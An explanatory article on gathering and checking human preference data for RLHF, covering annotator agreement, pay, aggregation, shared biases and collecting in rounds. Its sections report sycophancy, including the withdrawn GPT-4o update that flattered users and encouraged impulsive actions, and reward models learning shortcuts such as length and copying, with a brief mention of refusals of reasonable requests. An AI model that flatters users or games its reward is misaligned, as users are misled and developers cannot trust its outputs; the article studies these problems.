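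Repeats help to separate unstable answers from lasting differences between people. If changes of mind are independent, dividing the alpha between annotators by the alpha of annotators with themselves estimates how well their settled preferences would agree:

0.239 / 0.509 = 0.47

In Kreutzer and colleagues' figures for students comparing translations, students' inconsistency with their own earlier answers lowered agreement between them from about 0.47 to 0.24. They would still have disagreed a lot if each had always judged the same pair the same way. If they remembered some of their earlier answers, agreement without this inconsistency would be higher than 0.47. Explaining the task further is likely to reduce the remaining disagreement only if it comes from misunderstanding the task, so the developer should also ask a few annotators to explain the choices on which they consistently differ.

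### Screening and training annotators

InstructGPT annotators who hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other more often than those who had passed it. Ouyang and colleagues also found that both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about equally often. The test may still have helped by removing people who would have done much worse. A developer could check this by having a few applicants who fail the test judge some pairs anyway.

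Testing annotators for knowledge has a clearer purpose. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The company required a relevant degree for science and mathematics tasks, work experience for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. Annotators could search the web to check facts but couldn't use language models, because they might have relied on a model's judgement instead of their own. For an earlier dataset in the series, applicants had to pass a training course and trial assignments. These requirements make recruitment slower and more expensive.

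Training can change which ratings annotators choose as well as how carefully they read. Annotators managed by Scale AI, one of NVIDIA's suppliers, mostly called one response "better" or "much better", while those working for another supplier, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". NVIDIA suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though the two groups also judged different kinds of prompt. A developer with several suppliers should send some of the same pairs to all of them.

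Gooding and Mansoor cite *A study on annotation interfaces for summary comparison* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) as evidence that the interface also affects how often annotators agree about summaries. A developer could test a new layout by randomly assigning annotators to the old or new version. The test should include items with known answers, because a layout that draws everyone's eye to the same superficial feature would also raise agreement.

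### Paying for quality

Annotators paid by the pair earn more by reading less. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate how many checks a company needs to detect this. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Usually, an expert checks the annotator by judging some of the same pairs, but careful annotators also disagree with experts when two responses are close in quality. On three of the four preference datasets the researchers examined, even an ideal test would require an expert to judge roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator. A company that can afford this every week could hire the experts to annotate instead.

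Liu and colleagues propose repeats instead. The two rates of agreement are:

with an expert: (1 + cη) / 2

with oneself: (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here c measures how closely the annotator's preferences match the expert's, and δ/2 is the chance that a careful person changes their answer. Suppose a company wants to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs, with a 5% risk of misjudging either. If 75% of people would choose the same response in each pair, c is 0.25.

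| Check | Always careful | Guesses on a fifth | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, c = 0.25 | 62.5% | 60% | about 4,100 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | about 110 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.6 | 70% | 66% | about 1,500 |

(The first figure is far above 500 because this test only counts agreements. The ideal test also uses the exact chance that each response is chosen, which a company wouldn't know.)

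Repeated comparisons work much better as a check if careful annotators almost always repeat their choices. But in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same response again only 68% of the time, which is closer to the last row. Annotators can also pass this check by following a simple rule, so repeats are safest when combined with comparisons whose answers are already known.

The company can then tie pay to the results. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the share of checks passed. They measure how much each loses relative to an ideal contract, in which the company could see exactly how careful the annotator was. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size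 with the bonus and to 25% with proportional pay.

This is a theoretical result for large numbers of checks, under the assumption that annotators can pass only by putting in more effort. Real annotators will also learn which answers pass. If pay depends on agreeing with colleagues, someone with an unusual but sincere preference earns more by guessing what the others will choose. It seems wiser to base bonuses mainly on questions with known answers, and to treat disagreement with colleagues only as a reason to look more closely.

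### Combining several judgements

When several people have judged a pair, the simplest rule is to record the majority's choice, but this is an expensive way to label training data. By the (2p − 1)² rule for weighing accuracy, one judgement that is right 84% of the time is worth 0.45, and a majority of three, right 93% of the time, is worth 0.73. Three single judgements of different pairs would be worth 1.36. A developer with plenty of prompts will usually learn more by spending the money on new pairs and saving majority votes for the test set, where wrong labels can hide real improvements.

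NVIDIA used a more elaborate rule for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. NVIDIA removed a pair if anyone said that neither response was valid. Otherwise it kept the three judgements closest to one another, discarded the pair if those differed by more than 2, and rounded their average to a whole number. Here are some invented examples:

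| Judgements | Judgements kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −3, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| −2, −2, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
| −1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 1 | 0, a tie |
| −3, 1, 2 | None | Pair discarded |

The rule protects the data from a single careless answer, as in the first row. But the group in the second row, divided three to two, gets the same label as the first. In the third row, two people out of three lean the same way, but the result is a tie, and NVIDIA doesn't use ties to train its reward models.

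The rule also makes the published kappa of 0.890 less impressive, because it removes most disagreement before anyone measures it. Three people pressing buttons at random would have a weighted kappa of about 0.8 on the remaining pairs, but only 28% of their pairs would remain. The share of pairs discarded is therefore more informative about the annotators than the kappa is.

NVIDIA's reward models trained on these data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a standard test, about 10 points above the best earlier result. But the dataset also had more pairs, harder prompts and more specialised annotators than its predecessor, so the gain doesn't show that this way of combining judgements is better than a majority vote.

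### Dropping contested pairs

Discarding pairs on which annotators disagree could remove the most instructive examples, even though it makes a dataset look cleaner. Gooding and Mansoor tested the effect with OpenAI's Reddit summaries. In one pair, 22 annotators all preferred the same summary, and in another they split 11 to 11. The researchers trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range, and a random sample.

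The model trained on the balanced range predicted people's choices in new pairs most accurately, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also checked how well each model's rewards ranked news summaries compared with experts' scores (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation):

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
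|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Training a reward model only on pairs that annotators disagree about works poorly on every measure. Gooding and Mansoor also argue that training only on high-agreement pairs teaches the model superficial features, and that a balanced range of agreement is better. When they used the reward models to train a summarizer, the balanced range again gave the best results, measured by overlap with reference summaries.

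The evidence for that second claim is thin. The researchers acknowledge that the random sample contained nearly the same mix of agreement as the balanced one, yet the models trained on them scored 0.69 and 0.35 on factual consistency. Such a large gap suggests that much of the variation is chance. The random sample also had the best average, so a developer doesn't need to select pairs for high agreement, and probably shouldn't discard every contested pair.

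Gooding and Mansoor also suggest creating and labelling easy pairs automatically, so annotators can concentrate on close ones. That could save money, as long as the easy pairs stay in the training data.

Dropping pairs also changes which subjects the data cover. The psychiatrists disagreed most about hallucinations and suicide, so a filter on disagreement would remove many of the examples where a bad response could do the most harm. The reward model would still have to score responses on those subjects, after training on fewer examples of them.

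### Keeping the distribution of votes

A developer can train on the share of votes each response receives instead of only recording the majority winner. If three of five annotators prefer A, the soft label for A is 60%. Each label is imprecise with so few votes, but the errors tend to average out over many pairs.

A single reward can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of people love and half hate. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proposes a reward model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale. For a divisive answer, the probabilities could have one peak near the bottom and another near the top, which would help a developer find such answers. The usual methods of training a policy still require a single number, so someone has to decide how much weight to give the people who dislike an answer.

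Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring reliability separately for each quality before choosing how to combine judgements. Where reliability is low, experts could state their general approach before they start, so the developer knows which approach led to each judgement. A crisis line might then give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers. Developers of a general chatbot can't choose so easily, because they don't know who the next user will be. Jafari and colleagues suggest treating strong disagreement among experts as a warning, and having the system respond more cautiously or refer such cases to a person.

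All of these options depend on detailed records, which add almost no expense. The developer should store each vote separately, with an anonymous code for the annotator, the version of the instructions and any reason given. It can then calculate a majority or an average at any time, whereas it can't recover the individual votes if it stores only the winner.

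## Biases that annotators share

Agreement checks find annotators who differ from one another, but they can't find a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose three annotators compare two answers to each of these questions:

| Question | Short answer | Long answer | All three choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet is the largest? | Saturn. | Jupiter, which has more than twice the mass of all the other planets combined. | Long |
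| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Jane Austen. | George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. | Long |
| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 90 °C. | 100 °C, although it boils at lower temperatures as you go up a mountain. | Long |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. | Sydney, the country's largest city and the home of its famous opera house. | Long |

The agreement rate is 100%, alpha is 1, and a majority vote changes no labels. But the capital of Australia is Canberra, so the annotators chose the correct answer three times and the longer answer four times, which makes length a better predictor of these labels than correctness.

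Suppose a simple reward model gives *a* points to the longer answer and *b* points to the correct one. Training keeps raising *a* because the longer answer never loses, but the Sydney record limits *b* to a little over half a point. When *a* reaches 3, *b* is about 0.58. For a new question with a short correct answer and a long wrong one, the model then predicts that 92% of people will choose the wrong one. More data averages out random errors, but more data like this would only make the model more certain of such predictions.

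### Length and formatting

Annotators can see at a glance that an answer is long and has neat headings, but they have to read it to judge whether every paragraph is useful. Length can also be a good reason to prefer an answer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate a thorough explanation above a vague one, and sometimes ask for more detail.

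Early reward models clearly favoured length. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes one trained on Anthropic's comparisons, whose rewards for 4,000 responses rose strongly with length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), ten common reward models all gave lower scores to concise versions of GPT-4's answers than to detailed ones. (A concise version can also leave out something useful, so this isn't purely an effect of length.)

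Findings from 2026 are more mixed. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses were only slightly longer on average, and length had a modest effect on the choice. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on school mathematics, where researchers can pad or shorten a solution without changing whether it is right. An older reward model favoured padding, while state-of-the-art ones sometimes penalised it. Still, a small bias in the labels can have a large effect on the policy, because the policy can keep lengthening its responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length.

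A developer can quickly check for length bias by measuring how often annotators chose the longer response. If they did so in 62% of pairs, and the reward model agrees with them on 65%, the model may have learned little besides length. The developer should then check its accuracy on pairs where annotators chose the shorter response.

The longer answers may have been better, so the 62% match doesn't prove that annotators are biased. Prompts that limit the length give better evidence. If annotators often prefer a 200-word email to the landlord when the user asked for under 120 words, they are probably ignoring the request. An overall match of 50% doesn't rule out bias either, since it could combine a 65% match on history questions with a 35% match on code.

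Formatting habits are another known bias. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that they and verbosity are easier to detect and correct than flattery, but gives no figures. To check for this bias, a developer can show some annotators the original responses and others the same words as plain text. If a response wins only with its headings and bullet points, the formatting decided the choice. That choice can still be reasonable, because numbered steps can make a recipe easier to follow.

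### Confident answers with factual errors

Checking a fact takes time, so annotators may trust an answer that sounds confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), using summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and another scored the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5.

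In the first experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers agreed fairly well about which texts contained factual errors (0.64 on a measure that, like alpha, corrects for chance). But they marked more factual errors in texts that answered a different prompt, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text less true. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts, so asking about accuracy separately may not isolate it.

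The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models write assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers' quality scores also correlated with scores for assertiveness, at 0.68.

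The correlation between confident tone and quality scores doesn't show that the tone raises the scores, because good answers may also sound more confident. The researchers acknowledge that their error checks weren't strictly unbiased. Annotators in the study also scored answers instead of choosing between them. Comparing answers might reduce the bias, since a contradiction gives the annotator a reason to look something up, but it might also make a cautious answer look worse beside a confident one.

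A developer can measure the problem in preference data by having experts fact-check a sample of pairs without seeing which response the annotators chose. Suppose the experts find 200 pairs in which exactly one response contains an error. Annotators chose the response with the error in 20 of the 100 pairs where it sounded cautious, and in 40 of the 100 where it sounded confident. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is probably real. Tone can mislead experts too, so giving them a plain list of each response's claims is safer. Experts also can't settle questions on which their field is divided.

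The developer can then give a random half of the annotators more time, web search and any relevant documents. If this half chooses fewer false responses than the other, the original problem was a lack of checking. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because annotators paid by the pair may not use the extra time, and a search can return the same popular misconception.

### Copying as a sign of accuracy

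Annotators can also share a shortcut. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise using human choices, it mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for statements that the source didn't support:

| How the model was trained | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
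|---|---|---|
| No training on summaries | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| On summaries written by people | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| On annotators' choices | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| On both | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

A copied sentence usually stays true, but models of that time paraphrased badly and often mixed up names. The researchers had told annotators to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. If this explanation is right, the annotators were following incomplete instructions.

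But annotators also preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by people, for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A program that copied the first three sentences did even better against the human summaries, and narrowly beat the trained model. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some annotators were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, which is a fast way to confirm it is accurate. The researchers collected data continuously while the model trained, which made quality control harder, and they failed to catch the shortcut. Another possible reason the human summaries lost is that the researchers cut articles off at 500 tokens, so a human summary of a full news story could include facts the annotators couldn't see. This would matter less for Reddit posts, which are usually shorter.

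The hired annotators may also have agreed with one another about summaries more often than they agreed with the researchers, as we would expect if they shared a habit that the researchers didn't. This is weak evidence, though, because the paper's agreement figures conflict.

The final evaluation couldn't reveal the problem, because annotators from the same company judged the finished model using the same instructions. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous" for that reason. The model trained on written summaries scored slightly higher on both tasks by an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries, even though annotators had preferred the other model's summaries for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. Overlap is a crude measure of quality, but a disagreement this large is a good reason to read some of the summaries.

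### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is harder to spot than length, because agreeing with the user is often right. Annotators may prefer agreement because it is pleasant to read, particularly if they wrote the prompt themselves, or because they share the user's false belief.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias toward agreement with the user in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers measured how well each feature predicted the human choice. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, all else equal. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

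They also wrote prompts about 266 misconceptions, in which a user might state a false belief and ask for a comment. Five people compared persuasive responses that agreed with the user against truthful responses that explained the mistake. They tended to choose the truthful response, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The five had no internet access and weren't the users who held the false beliefs, so the experiment mostly measures whether a good argument for a falsehood can fool a third party. A reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 preferred the false response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful response corrected the user without explanation, the reward model preferred the false one 95% of the time, across all difficulty levels.

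Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three human datasets in which the user made some claim. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user:

| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Equal | Chosen response agreed less | Agreed more, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
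| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement is modest, and in Community Alignment it almost disappears. The largest gap in the main results is for false or unjustified claims about morality and relationships in Chatbot Arena, where annotators chose the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap for valid factual claims was 14.2 points. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred less agreement with false or unjustified claims about morality and relationships (−2.3 points). The researchers nonetheless argue that the preference is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which would weaken the case that annotators teach models to flatter.

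Some of these categories may be small, because the researchers required only that each have more than 100 comparisons. A category near that minimum would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The researchers suggest that the datasets differ because of who judged and in what role: crowdworkers acting as users, real users of a public website, or annotators recruited in five countries. The prompts and responses also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

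Even a modest preference can have a large effect on the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training at first pushes the policy towards agreement if, among the original model's responses, those that agree with the user's belief have a higher average reward. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer agreement with a false belief to a correction, so agreement earns ln(60/40) = 0.41 more reward. The policy starts out agreeing 30% of the time, and the developer gives the penalty for drifting from the original model a weight of *k*. The best policy under that penalty, by a formula that Ziegler and colleagues also use, multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/*k*):

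| Weight of the penalty, *k* | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

Real training usually stops before this optimum, and real responses also differ in other ways. But a 60% preference among annotators can still produce a model that agrees almost every time.

Sycophancy may also have sources other than annotators' choices. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. However, public human preference data is scarce, so the preference labels for these models may have come largely from other language models. Sharma and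 colleagues had also found sycophancy before reinforcement learning, but point out that a reward model that strongly discouraged it should have trained it out.

Developers can test annotators with pairs of prompts that differ in one feature, such as the user's opinion. One user writes, "I can stop paying rent until the boiler is fixed, can't I?" and the other writes, "I can't stop paying rent until the boiler is fixed, can I?" Each prompt goes to a different random group of annotators, and both groups compare the same two answers, one saying yes and one saying no. If 42% choose "yes" in the first group and 30% in the second, the user's opinion has shifted the choice by 12 percentage points. Detecting a shift of that size reliably takes about 250 judgements per group, spread over many prompts.

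The edit must change nothing else, which is hard to guarantee. Annotators may behave differently if they notice that the prompts are artificial, and the method tests only features the developer has thought of. On matters of taste, such as which colour to paint a bedroom, the best answer should depend on what the user likes.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's earlier account,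 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

These clicks differ from paid comparisons. A user judges one response to their own prompt, without guidelines, and only if they choose to. A paid annotator compares several responses, often to someone else's prompt, and the guidelines can tell them to penalise flattery. The case is therefore evidence about user feedback and doesn't show that paid annotation failed. It doesn't show that paid comparisons prevent sycophancy either, because OpenAI doesn't say what its primary reward signal was based on.

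Asking users to compare responses might not have prevented the release. OpenAI's trials with small groups of users, which draw on side-by-side preferences as well as clicks and usage, suggested that people liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Clicks and comparisons both record what someone thinks of a response before they have seen the results of following its advice.

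### The opening words of a response

An annotator in a hurry may read the first sentence carefully and skim the rest. Lambert's textbook calls this *prefix bias*, meaning that the start of a response has too much influence on the choice. The study it cites, *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025), examines the narrower question of how reward models react when phrases such as "I am a woman." are put in front of responses.

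One reward model was trained on votes from a Reddit forum about legal advice. When "I am a woman" was added to the start of one of two identical answers, the model gave that copy the higher score 98.8% of the time. This rate doesn't show how large the advantage was, because even a tiny one can produce a rate near 100% if it is consistent. A more informative test used pairs of different answers, where adding the phrase to the worse one lowered the model's accuracy by up to 18 points, from 79%.

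The bias probably came from the training data, because different language models started with different preferences and ended up with similar ones after training on the Reddit votes. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data preferred responses without any such phrase, perhaps because it is odd for a chatbot to call itself a woman. These results don't directly show that annotators favour one group, since the researchers added the phrases after people had voted.

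Developers can test whether annotators favor an opening phrase such as "Great question!" by showing two groups the same pair of similar answers, with the phrase added to a different answer for each group. If annotators choose each answer more often when it has the phrase, they are rewarding the phrase. This test works only for openings that carry no information, because a first sentence that answers the question directly is a good reason to prefer a response.

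### Annotators who ask a language model

An annotator can also paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its choice. If many annotators use the same chatbot, they will agree with one another and probably give the same answer when they see a pair again, so checks of agreement and consistency will make the data look better. The reward model will then learn the chatbot's biases from labels that the developer paid for as human judgements. Developers can forbid this, as NVIDIA did, but a ban doesn't show how many annotators comply.

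To check whether annotators are letting chatbots choose for them, a developer could collect pairs on which popular chatbots choose one response and a trusted group of people, working under supervision, choose the other. Annotators who nearly always side with the chatbots deserve a closer look, though some may just have similar tastes. The check will also miss anyone who uses a chatbot that the developer hasn't tried.

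### Correcting the data

Removing a bias can also remove a real preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two ways to make rewards depend less on length, one of which balances the lengths of responses in the training data. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Bias corrections are safer for features that should never matter. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training pair, added random identity phrases to the responses, and kept the original labels. The phrases then had much less effect on the reward model's choices, with little loss of accuracy. The same method would be wrong for agreement with the user, which should matter when the user is right. For agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often users' claims are valid and rebalancing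 the data. If users are nearly always right, a reward model can learn to reward agreement itself, so the developer needs more pairs in which the user is wrong and the preferred response corrects them.

Verifying the labels can also change what the model learns. In the four-question example, correcting the Australian label would make the correct answer win all four comparisons and the longer answer only three. Training would then keep raising the reward for correctness, while the reward for length would settle at a little over half a point.

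## Collecting in rounds as the model changes

A dataset with accurate labels still goes out of date, because the developer uses it to change the model that wrote the responses. Suppose the first drafts of the landlord email contain between zero and three details, such as the dates of the phone calls. People like a few details but find a long list tiresome, so the true value of an email with d details is d − 0.1d². A simple reward model that has seen only these drafts might learn to add 0.7 for every detail. On the first drafts its predictions are within 5 percentage points of the truth, but they get much worse beyond that range:

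| Details in the two emails | People who prefer the one with more | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 1 | 77% | 80% |
| 5 against 3 | 60% | 80% |
| 8 against 3 | 38% | 97% |

Training pushes the policy towards writing emails with eight details, but no annotator has judged such an email. If people compared an email with six details to one with eight, 69% would choose the one with six. Collecting these comparisons would therefore reveal the problem, which more comparisons of the original drafts wouldn't do.

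Judgements of the current policy's responses are called *on-policy* data. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means data from the latest version of the policy, but Lambert says that for preference data it more loosely means responses from the current family of models. He cites research showing that on-policy data works better than popular public datasets, which pool responses from many models.

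Quality checks go out of date too. Ziegler and colleagues explain that their vendor, Scale AI, tested annotators with questions built from the original model's texts. At first, annotators couldn't tell these questions from real work, but they could have as the policy changed. Test pairs with known answers therefore need to be replaced along with the candidate responses.

### One round, step by step

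1. The current policy writes varied candidates for a fresh set of prompts.
2. Annotators compare them, and the developer checks the batch before using it.
3. The developer sets aside a random part of the batch as a test set. Whole conversations should go to one side or the other, because turns from one conversation share most of their text.
4. The developer retrains the reward model on the remaining judgements from this round and all earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues restarted from the original language model each time, which avoids training repeatedly on the oldest data.
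5. The policy trains against the new reward model, which stays fixed until the next round.
6. Annotators compare the new policy's responses with the old one's. If the new policy is better, it writes the next batch of candidates.

Before step 4, the developer can measure how out of date the old reward model is. Suppose it predicts 64% of the choices in the previous test set but only 58% in the new one. The model may be out of date, or the new pairs may be harder because both answers are good. If the retrained model reaches 62% on the new test set, the old one was at least partly out of date. If the retrained model also gets 58%, the pairs are probably harder or the annotators less consistent.

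### Evidence for continuing to collect

For summaries and for continuing stories in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of spending the same number of labels. One policy learned from judgements of the original model's texts only. For the other, annotators kept judging new texts while the policy trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. They collected the labels on this schedule:

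labels due = initial labels + (total − initial) × (1 − (1 − t)²)

Here t is the share of training completed. Three quarters of the remaining labels were due by the halfway point, while the policy still had time to learn from them.

| Task | Labels | Continuing collection preferred | Original texts only preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |
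| Positive story continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive story continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, but its results table gives 64%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Both figures exceed 50% by much more than the 3-point margin of error from sampling 1,024 posts. But the researchers trained each version only once, and they say training runs vary considerably. In the same table, the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels was preferred only 40% of the time over one trained on 30,000. More labels should have helped, so a gap that large suggests that chance could also explain much of the advantage of continuing collection.

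The style results make sense if those tasks are easy to learn. Language models can recognise positive writing from very few examples, and 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. A reward model that can already recognise a quality may stay accurate when the policy changes. For summaries, the researchers noticed that the policy trained only on judgements of the original texts often made inaccurate statements. But the annotators favoured copied sentences, so their preference isn't clear evidence of better summaries.

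Collecting data continuously was also hard to manage. A bug in one part of the system stopped everything. By the time the vendor identified a careless annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that annotator's choices. The researchers recommended collecting in separate batches, which leaves time to check the data and to fix one part of the system without rerunning the others.

### Meta's weekly batches

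Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, an average of about 100,000 per batch. It trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF, so several batches could come from the same version. Touvron and colleagues say that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it hasn't been trained on the new kinds of response the chat model produces, so Meta gathered comparisons on the latest version before tuning the next.

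On-policy data can be used alongside other preference data. Meta began with public datasets while its own were still small, and kept the public data in the mixture later because it did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set. At an accuracy of about 63%, the result on each set has a margin of error of 3 points. Pooling all the sets gives a more precise average, but the average can hide a fall in accuracy on the newest responses, so a developer should also report accuracy on the latest batch.

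The policy can also lose skills between rounds. Meta's third version, trained only on the best responses from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues report that adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this, but they give no figures. A developer should therefore keep some old prompts in every evaluation, including prompts for skills that the current round isn't meant to improve.

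### Buying data on a schedule

Few companies describe what it is like to buy preference data in rounds. Lambert does, but his account is one practitioner's experience, and prices may have changed. His example is a contract of about $500,000, which he calls a smaller one, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and the vendor use the first weeks for calibration, working out what the instructions mean in practice, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the data from these weeks. The buyer aims to see the data clearly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

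This leaves little time to collect on-policy data. Suppose it takes two weeks to retrain the reward model and the policy and test the result:

| Weeks | Who writes the candidates | What that policy has learned from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Original policy | No data from this contract |
| 4–5 | First update | Week 1 |
| 6 | Second update | Weeks 1–3 |

Half the comparisons are between responses from the original policy, and the first update depends entirely on the batch most likely to contain annotators' misunderstandings. A small pilot before the contract starts and a faster training process would both help.

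A team may not be able to postpone a batch, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead. Lambert says buyers must book annotators for mathematics and code weeks in advance. A team that isn't ready may have to keep paying for judgements of a model it no longer trusts. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model.

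He also warns that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the results. Discounts on the first batches are common, but a discounted batch isn't worth buying if the developer can't use it yet.

### Using AI to extend human judgements

One way to lower the cost is to have people judge a small set carefully and language models judge the rest. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with 40 million pairs from public datasets. Over 99% of the samples contained prompts or responses written by language models, and many of the existing labels were poor.

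The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. For each pair, language models described the task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what the user probably wanted, and how to judge the two responses. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, joined later by some of the researchers, then checked these descriptions and chose the better response. They had to use a search engine to check facts and could ask language models for help, but they made the final decision themselves. The researchers call these *gold* labels.

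Language models produced cheaper *silver* labels, which trained the reward model. After each round, the researchers tested it on the gold pairs and used its mistakes to decide what to label next. If p is the probability it gave to the correct choice, they looked up this many similar pairs:

8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

A wrong prediction led to eight new pairs, a less confident correct one (p = 0.6) to four, and a confident correct one (p = 0.9) to one. Several language models then voted on each new pair after reading up to eight similar pairs that people had labelled.

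The second stage involved no new human judgements. The researchers trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs. They discarded the other 14 million, but in an experimental version they reversed the labels instead.

### How closely the labels matched people's

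To test the labelling methods, the researchers had gold pairs labelled again in four ways:

| Who labelled the pairs again | Agreement, objective pairs | Agreement, subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison with the gold labels is biased in favour of the last row, which appears to beat human judgement. People made those labels with help from language models, so methods that also use language models have an advantage over people working alone. The similar examples came from the gold set too, and near-duplicates could have given away some answers. The more useful comparison is between the first two rows, where people without AI help came closer to the gold labels than the language models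 did, especially on subjective pairs.

For the second stage, people checked a random sample of the automatic decisions:

| Reward models making the decision | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older public models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on gold labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

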